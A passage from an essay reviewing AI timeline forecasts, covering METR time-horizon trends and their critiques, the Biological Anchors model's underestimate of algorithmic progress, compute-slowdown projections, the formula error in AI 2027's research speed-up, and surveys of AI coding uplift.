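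Forecasts that relied on the long-run rate soon fell behind. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that this rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was real, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 5-hour horizon. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but by March thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

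The speed-up could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a seven-month doubling time.

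One reader thought the slowdown had already begun. On METR's chart, 80% horizons seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise quickly as reinforcement learning expanded, and return to their earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown. Since the two measures had previously risen together, other readers suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates.

A temporary speedup still brings the forecast forward permanently. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, it gains 3.4 extra doublings and ends up about ten times higher than it would otherwise have been. At the old pace, those extra doublings would have taken another two years. A forecaster who expects the slow trend to return should therefore draw it from the current horizon rather than extending the original line.

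The evidence from later in 2026 goes against a slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a doubled pace at Anthropic relative to March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already includes most of the fast years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this speedup as 1.3 to 3 times, with most of the gain probably coming from AI's own work on research. The evidence covers one company, which redacted most of what METR found most informative. It also doesn't show that the boost from reinforcement learning has lasted, since help from AI could have made up for its decline. But a forecaster who went back to a seven-month doubling time at the start of 2026 would have expected roughly the opposite of a speedup.

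### A faster trend or a different test

Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may arise because METR plots systems by release date, and companies have been releasing models sooner after training them. titotal cites a rumoured delay of seven months for GPT-4 and one of about a month for xAI's Grok 3. If the delay fell by six months over two years of releases, the first and last models finished training two and a half years apart, so a measured doubling time of four months should be five. AI 2027's write-up had cited the shrinking delay as a reason to expect superexponential growth. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay implies slower growth than the chart shows, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

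In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) plots the share of METR's tasks that each system solves against its release date. The line steepens at about 25%, roughly where the very short tasks run out and the longer HCAST problems begin. Lewis suspects that this change in tasks explains the steepening. HCAST problems may separate good systems from slightly better ones more sharply, because each is a chain of many small steps. If an AI's reliability on a single step improves from 98% to 99%, its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 36% to about 60%. Steady improvement could therefore produce a steeper line once systems reach the longer tasks.

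This would also explain Barry's odd finding that giving Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect record on short tasks lowered its estimated horizon. METR fits one slope to two kinds of task that may need different slopes, and once the failures on short tasks are removed, the curve can fit the long tasks more closely.

*METR Time Horizons* checked the speed-up against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Lewis doubts that the index independently confirms the speed-up. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models released at about the same time. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates them less sharply, shows no speed-up. Lewis calls this evidence far from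 conclusive.

If Lewis is right, forecasters should stop saying that AI progress sped up in 2024, but they should not return to a seven-month doubling time. The short tasks would have made early progress look too slow, and the slope on long tasks would be the better guide to when AI will reach a threshold of 167 hours. Forecasters have reason to expect the old rate again only if the 2024 change was a temporary boost. If the change was lasting or came from a change in the test, the recent rate is the better guide, with some allowance for the shorter release delays.

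### The scale on the vertical axis

Lewis's more basic objection, which applies to every curve in this family, is that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Benchmarks can show which of two systems is more capable but not by how much, and a claim that progress is accelerating depends on the size of the differences.

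Hours are not reliable units of capability, though they seem more solid than test scores because they have a true zero and everyone knows what they mean. Lewis illustrates the problem with METR's estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, the 426-minute step between these two successive versions would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Equal multiples of time are not reliable units either, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in difficulty.

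Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people, and not from AI itself. The time a person needs grows very quickly as a task gets harder for them. A graduate student might finish in an hour a proof that would take most adults weeks of study. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time by the same amount, an AI that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Lewis finds that each doubling of METR's horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of the tasks, so progress that is exponential in the horizon is linear in the share of tasks solved.

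Converting the data to different units cannot change a forecast date if the forecaster also converts the curve and the threshold, but it can change which curve seems natural to extend. Suppose an AI solves 70% of the suite. A forecaster who extends the straight line in tasks solved reaches 100% after five more doublings and has to stop there, while one who extends the exponential in hours can continue to a month, a year or a century. Both are extending the simplest trend in their chosen units, and neither has a reason from the data to prefer those units.

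The dispute over superexponential growth is partly about units too. If an infinite horizon requires only finite ability, an AI's ability could improve at a steady rate while its horizon rose to infinity. The curve would then bend upward only because of how hours relate to ability. That relationship is unknown beyond 30 hours, so the horizon could bend towards the AI 2027 curve or away from it.

An AI's time horizon in hours may be a poor measure of its economic value, even though employers pay for labour by the hour. As horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI help slowed them down by 20% to finding that it sped them up by perhaps 20%, with many caveats, which is far less than a fivefold gain in productivity. Lewis thinks economic indicators such as employment are the least bad summary of AI progress, because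 people care about them directly. Lewis would also rather see forecasters argue about specific events than about capability in general. Unlike a doubling of unemployment, which matters whatever scale a researcher uses, a one-year time horizon matters only if someone can show what an AI that has one would do.

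## Projecting compute and algorithmic progress

A curve fitted to time horizons or test scores leaves out the causes of the growth. Compute-based forecasts start from those causes. Davidson's formula for effective compute covers most of them, and a fuller version adds training time, which is how long developers spend training a single model:

`effective compute = chip spending × FLOP per second per dollar × training time × algorithmic gain`

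Suppose spending doubles in a year, chips do 1.4 times as much per dollar, training times stay the same and methods become 1.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 4.2-fold. The time to arrival follows as it does for any exponential trend, but the distances are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, instead of doublings:

`years to arrival = orders of magnitude to cross / log10(yearly growth factor)`

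At 4.2-fold growth, each order of magnitude takes 1.6 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a simpler version in 1988. He estimated that the human brain does about 10^13 operations a second, projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at about the same time. By 1999 he had moved the date for human-level AI to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. Human-level AI did not arrive around 2010, although supercomputers had matched his estimate for the brain in 2008, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, acknowledges in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an attack on the whole approach.

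### The Biological Anchors forecast

Moravec estimated how much compute a human-level AI would need to run. Training one would take far more, and Cotra's 2020 report estimated that amount instead. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022) explains the steps in Cotra's estimate.

Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does about 10^15 FLOP a second, give or take a factor of 100, and added a factor of ten in case AI is less efficient than a brain. At roughly 10 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside a neural network), this implies a network of 10^15 parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. Measured relationships between a network's size and the training it needs then gave:

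`training compute = H × 10^30 FLOP`

H is the "effective horizon length" in seconds, which is different from METR's time horizon. It is how long the AI must work on something before it is possible to tell whether a change to the network has helped. In Karnofsky's example, if an AI can learn to write essays by practising one good next sentence at a time, each attempt is short and takes little compute, but if it has to practise on whole essays, training takes far more. Cotra could not determine which values of H were right, so used three ranges of one second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

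Three other anchors skip this calculation or change it. Epoch AI's 2022 summary gives these approximate medians, all for the methods of 2020:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a child growing up | 10^28 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | brain-sized network, attempts of seconds to minutes | 10^32 FLOP |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP |
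| Neural network, medium horizon | attempts of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | attempts of days to years | 10^37 FLOP |
| Evolution | AI has to repeat all the computation done by animals' nervous systems | 10^41 FLOP |

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying the 10^16 seconds that animals with neurons have existed by about 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, as if they were all nematode worms. Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined 65% of the weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

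In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better methods to halve the compute required every two to three years. Her forecast put an eventual limit on all three trends. Combining them with the anchors gave a median of 2052 for when a developer could afford to train transformative AI.

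### The input that was wrong

Astral Codex Ten revisited the forecast in February 2026, using John Crox's comparison from a year earlier of Davidson's version of the model with trends measured by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, so they had more or less foreseen the data-centre boom, but neither had allowed for longer training runs. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI estimated at 3-fold. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

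Cotra's central anchors are near 10^35 FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. The table shows separate corrections for the two parts of the error.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both as assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
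| Only physical compute corrected | 4.6-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Measured in orders of magnitude per year, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall.

Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and adding that of the report's four main components, this one got the least time. Cotra also described the estimates as very much in flux in the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*. The main source for the number was a 2020 study of image-recognition networks by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching the 2012 performance of one network, AlexNet, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months.

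Cotra then assumed a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's, because large groups of researchers had worked directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet practise on a transformative AI. Improving one might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Without this adjustment, algorithmic progress would have been about 1.7-fold a year, still far short of 3-fold, and the crossing time would have fallen from 22 years to 18. The choice of evidence therefore caused most of the error, and Cotra's adjustment added to it.

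Cotra's median was ten years later than the 22-year figure implies. A single growth rate leaves out the ceilings and the probability that Cotra reserved for higher requirements. It may also overstate the growth Cotra originally assumed, because the report's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years at that pace.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers, and argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Biological Anchors very close to current expectations. Crox's results support this argument less well than they seem to, because Crox also changed a second input. In a version of the model that gave 2040 for full automation of the economy, the measured growth rates moved the date to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute required from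 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, having estimated that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That cut alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. The larger correction was therefore a new judgement about the compute required, which Crox conceded was hard to ground in data.

The corrected model's match with current expectations also does not prove it right, because forecasters who now expect AGI around 2030 often reason from similar models. Nobody can observe how much effective compute AGI takes until it exists.

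A commenter in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* offers another explanation, that Biological Anchors forecast too late a date mainly because it ignored AI's own contribution to AI research. The omission was important, since adding that effect moved Davidson's median ten years earlier. But it can't explain the shortfall in measured growth between 2020 and 2025, when AI had barely begun to speed up research.

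### Which critics found the weak point

Most of the argument at the time was about the anchors. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found its treatment of horizon length the most contentious part, and Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty. The anchors look strange, and the human-lifetime anchor has probably failed already. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute passed that anchor's level of 10^28 FLOP around 2025, without a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

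Yet the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Astral Codex Ten finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The choice of anchor also matters less when growth is faster. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about nine years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth and about five at 10.7-fold.

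Yudkowsky also argues, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge about building AI advances, and how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can extend a graph of available computing power, but the growth of knowledge is much harder to quantify, and "we know almost nothing" about the computing power required at each level. In his view, not knowing any one of these is enough to make the predicted date unreliable, as Moravec's forecast had shown. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the biological anchors report was a tool for informing timelines and had never been presented as a complete forecast.

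Cotra got the second of Yudkowsky's quantities wrong. But Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion, that some new kind of method would make the calculation irrelevant, just as effort alone could not have produced an aeroplane before people knew how to build one. Astral Codex Ten finds no such change of method up to early 2026. The reasoning models of 2024 sped up the time-horizon trend, but they extended existing methods. Yudkowsky did get the direction right, arguing that AI would come before the 2050s either because current methods succeeded quickly or because researchers found better ones in the meantime. The third quantity is still open. Crox lowered it by nearly four orders of magnitude based on one estimate. That reduction equals more than nine years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, but less than four at 10.7-fold.

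The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to identifying where the forecast failed. Nostalgebraist mainly complained that the model, though elaborate, rested on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as Moore's law describes. Prices did keep falling, so that assumption did not cause the failure. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent time on the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten credits the underlying point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs that its maker has hardly examined.

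Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, argued for ranges instead of fixed values and guessed correctly that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed. The table shows that allowing algorithmic progress of anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, with everything else unchanged, would have given crossing dates from 2033 to 2042. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one forecasters now consider most likely.

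Cotra published a spreadsheet that let readers change the inputs, but Alexander's 2022 essay shows how the results can mislead. Alexander reweighted the anchors, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in compute prices and sped up algorithmic progress to a doubling every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and Alexander concluded that the changes didn't do much. But several of them moved the date later while faster algorithmic progress moved it earlier, so they partly offset each other, and even the faster rate was only 1.6-fold a year. Readers can find a weak input only if they change it separately and by a large enough amount.

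### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Researchers can count the FLOP in a training run, but they have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same result. The estimate depends on which result they choose. Astral Codex Ten notes later research in which the apparent pace varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks. On an easy task such as matching AlexNet, researchers have already found most of the compute savings. Forecasters care about frontier tasks, where more savings remain but older methods may never have succeeded, leaving nothing to compare.

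The measured gain from a new algorithm also depends on scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, greatly outperforms older designs in large training runs but does worse in small ones. The formula for effective compute ignores this difference and treats the gain as a fixed multiplier. Some gains also don't carry over between families of models, because developers who tune the settings of one family to save compute may have to start again with the next.

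Definitions of algorithmic progress also differ. According to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work, models become about three times cheaper to develop each year, a figure that counts better training data as well as better techniques. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, close to the 10.7 in Crox's comparison. Forethought cites Epoch AI's trends for its estimate, so the figure is not independent confirmation.

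Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead infer algorithmic progress from METR's time horizons, an approach that includes post-training. They compare small and large models from the same family to estimate how much longer the horizon gets when only compute increases. They find an elasticity of about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They credit better methods with any growth in the horizon that compute can't explain.

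A seven-month doubling time makes the horizon about 3.3 times as long each year. At an elasticity of 0.45, that growth requires roughly 14 times as much effective compute. If physical compute grew fourfold, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5.

Whitfill and colleagues also get 3.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, crossing Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years at the bottom of that interval and less than six at the top. The elasticity estimate comes from only two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the true value were 0.6 instead of 0.45, the rough calculation would give 1.8-fold a year, not far from the image recognition rate that Cotra started from.

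### If compute slows down

The Biological Anchors forecast was too late because its inputs grew faster than Cotra assumed. A forecaster who now extends 10.7-fold growth for another decade may predict too early a date, since spending can't multiply indefinitely. Whitfill and colleagues work out how a slowdown would affect METR's trend.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, and researchers improve their methods by running experiments, which also take compute:

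`dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ`

A is the algorithmic gain and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much more experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so A has to grow at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the result is:

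`growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute`

Here γ is the elasticity of about 0.45, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Slower compute growth slows the horizon's growth in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

The model depends on γ staying constant as language models get bigger. Across the Llama and Qwen families, the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training data, a single shared slope explains 95% of the variation within the families. Whitfill and colleagues don't call this decisive, because there is some sign of diminishing returns for the largest models.

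Their forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, as reported in 2025, in which growth continues at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, an AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as plain extrapolation predicts. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. There are some signs in the data of diminishing returns to compute, which would make the delays longer. A one-week horizon at 50% success, for example, would then be delayed by seven years instead of two.

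A slowdown delays distant thresholds more than near ones because more of their doublings come after it begins. If the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14 at the end of 2028, a threshold then two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

For the same reason, the most quoted of these delays is already less plausible. The extrapolation behind it starts from data up to 2025 and a seven-month doubling time. By February 2026, METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027. If each takes seven, it would do so in spring 2028. Both dates come before the projected slowdown would have much effect. Delays of several years remain possible for tasks that take years of work, or if the AI must succeed at a very high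 rate.

The model also assumes that only compute limits progress on methods, so adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, makes no difference. This rules out the speedup that many forecasters expect from AI doing research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods ever faster without more hardware, and say their forecast applies only until such a process begins. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%. That version assumes research staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had, and doesn't cover a workforce of AI systems.

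### Chips, power and money

So far chip supply shows little sign of slowing. Broadcom, which helps produce Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The third-quarter shipments had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates from disclosed power capacity that all of OpenAI's data centres together held the equivalent of about 1.7 million. One supplier's quarter is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it is evidence against a slowdown already being under way.

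Power could become a limit near the end of the decade. Crox estimated that electricity would seriously constrain a training run at about 10^29 FLOP, and that chips and data would run short at around 10^30. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year from there, it will reach 10^29 FLOP in about 2029, though developers can postpone the power constraint by spreading a training run over several sites.

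Money may be the tighter limit. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI concludes that making compute grow still faster would require dramatic economic changes. Even keeping up the current pace would be demanding, since spending that doubled every year would reach $8 trillion in three years, roughly 6% of the world economy. Recent growth also came partly from expanding reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain that rate of expansion.

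If spending and training times stop growing while the price of compute keeps halving every two and a half years, physical compute will grow only 1.3-fold a year. If methods still improve threefold a year, effective compute will grow about fourfold a year, and each order of magnitude will take 20 months instead of the current 12. If progress on methods slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, effective compute will grow 1.7-fold a year, and each order of magnitude will take about four and a half years.

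## Adding the effect of AI on AI research

The slowest of these projections assume that AI systems do none of the research. If they do some of it, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research further. Forecasters model this feedback by multiplying the pace of progress by a speed-up that grows as AI improves.

Suppose human researchers working without AI would reach a milestone in 24 months. If AI doubled their pace from today, they would reach it in 12 months. More realistically, the speed-up would start small and grow. The table splits the 24 months of progress into four equal parts, each with an assumed speed-up.

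| Part of the remaining progress | Assumed speed-up | Time it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months 1–6 | 1.1 | 5.5 months |
| Months 7–12 | 1.5 | 4 months |
| Months 13–18 | 2 | 3 months |
| Months 19–24 | 4 | 1.5 months |
| Total | | 14 months |

The milestone arrives ten months early. Half a month of that comes from the 1.1-fold speed-up, the only one a researcher could measure today, and the rest depends on guesses about how much future AI systems will help.

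Work that AI can't do limits the speed-up. If AI does a share f of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old pace, the job takes 1 − f of its former time:

`speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)`

If AI does part of the research work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, automating half the work doubles the pace, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 95% makes it twenty times as fast. If researchers spend half their time on things other than code, an AI that writes code instantly can at most double their speed. Time spent waiting for experiments to finish counts as unautomated work. Near full automation, small errors in the automated share greatly change the result, so a forecaster who assumes 95% when the true share is 90% gets twice the correct speed-up.

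Forecasters can also count the feedback twice, because a trend fitted to recent data already includes AI's help. If the time horizon doubles every four months and AI already makes research 1.5 times as fast, researchers without AI would need six months per doubling. Applying future speed-ups to the four-month figure would make the forecast date too early. The AI Futures Project corrected an error of this kind in its model in August 2026.

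### The error in AI 2027's speed-up

AI 2027's model started with a speed-up of about 1.1 in 2025 and ended, on Lifland's median estimate, with 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. To fill in the values between, the code multiplied the speed-up by a constant factor for each month of progress. Lifland had meant to do this only to the gain above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. With x as the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the two formulas are:

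`published speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x`

`intended speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x`

They agree at both ends but differ everywhere else.

| Progress toward a superhuman coder | Published | Intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the distance before the start | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Start | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The model then averaged the speed-up with 1, because AI's help with research was not supposed to make compute grow faster. In Lifland's median case, a superhuman coder was about 60 months of progress away at the 2024 pace. Adding up the time for each step gives about 31 months with the published formula and 39 with the intended one. The eight-month difference is close to the nine-month shift in the forecasters' median when they fixed this error alone.

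titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. With Jurkovic's settings, the speed-up for 2022 came out at about 0.6, as if AI tools had made researchers much slower. Jurkovic's own estimate in the write-up was that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30% between 2022 and 2024. To get a speed-up of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from the published formula, titotal calculated, the final value would have to be only 1.17, which would leave almost no feedback.

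The error also worsened the model's fit to past time horizons. After the forecasters corrected the error, the superexponential version fitted METR's data much better. The exponential version fitted the three oldest systems worse and the systems since 2024 better. The forecasters admitted that the good superexponential fit was largely luck, since they had not checked the model against past data before publishing it. A good fit would have been weak support anyway, because several different curves fit the same data, but the bad fit did help reveal the error.

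The forecast changed much more after fixes for every problem that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and for a few that the forecasters found themselves. In the time-horizon version of the model with Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Counted from publication in April 2025, the median wait nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55.

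The forecasters replied that such revisions are normal in a young field and that 30% is still a substantial chance. That is a fair reason to take 2027 seriously, but readers who relied on the original median were using a date more than two years too early by the model's own assumptions. Lifland's personal median of 2030 held up much better.

### Extrapolating the speed-up itself

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to use AI's help with coding as a way of forecasting the Automated Coder. The simple version uses Kokotajlo's medians for uplift now (2), uplift at the milestone (20) and the doubling time of uplift minus one (five months):

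`months to arrival = 5 × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21`

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028.

The main reason to prefer uplift to time horizons is that its arrival threshold is less uncertain. Forecasters have proposed horizons from weeks to more than a century for an AI that could take over coding. For uplift, the full AI Futures Model gives a threshold of 32 and Kokotajlo chose 20, a difference of less than one doubling. The group also expects uplift minus one to grow roughly exponentially until AI is close to the milestone, so the forecast depends less on the dispute over superexponential growth. The group acknowledges that uplift is harder to measure.

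The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

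The present uplift matters most here, and the threshold matters least. Subtracting one from the uplift to get the gain magnifies small differences. An uplift of 1.2 is a gain of 0.2, five times the gain of 0.04 from an uplift of 1.04, and the resulting dates are almost a year apart.

A reader of the update objected that however much AI speeds up human programmers, the speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without them. If AI cannot do some essential part of the job, a company that fires its programmers will produce nothing. The formula for unautomated work supports this objection, since an uplift of 20 is possible while people still do 5% of the work. The full model deals with the objection by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and it uses the growth rate of uplift to estimate when that will happen. This assumption seems reasonable, but measurements of present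 uplift cannot test it.

The group's other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue the company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

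The growth rate is also disputable. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth will slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, so each tenfold rise would take 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

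Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they concede that they may have favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting that model's inputs.

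### What staff report and what METR measured

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a median coding uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and an average of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold in those seven months, or doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

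The two surveys are hard to compare. The 2025 figure is a median for people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 2026 figure is a geometric mean from a different survey. The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff would change the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown. That is true if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. But if the 1.25 was accurate and the true uplift in April was 2, the doubling time before any correction for Mythos Preview would be 3.5 months rather than two.

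METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

In a larger survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an unnecessary interactive dashboard that would once have taken days.

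METR also asked about other dates, using the same wording. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. Uplift minus one therefore doubled about every seven months over the past year, and respondents expected the next doubling to take about 20 months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a seven-month doubling time gives February 2029. However, most respondents don't work at leading AI companies, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

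People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In both trials, the developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which they could do with AI.

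In the second trial, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Those are uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. METR thinks they are probably too low, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely not to take part. Some refused to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

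The AI Futures Project sensibly treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The developers in the trial were using late-2025 AI on their own open-source projects. A forecaster estimating the uplift at an AI company in August 2026 has to adjust for better AI, different work and the enthusiasts missing from the trial, and the trial can't show how large any of those adjustments should be.

### From faster coding to faster research

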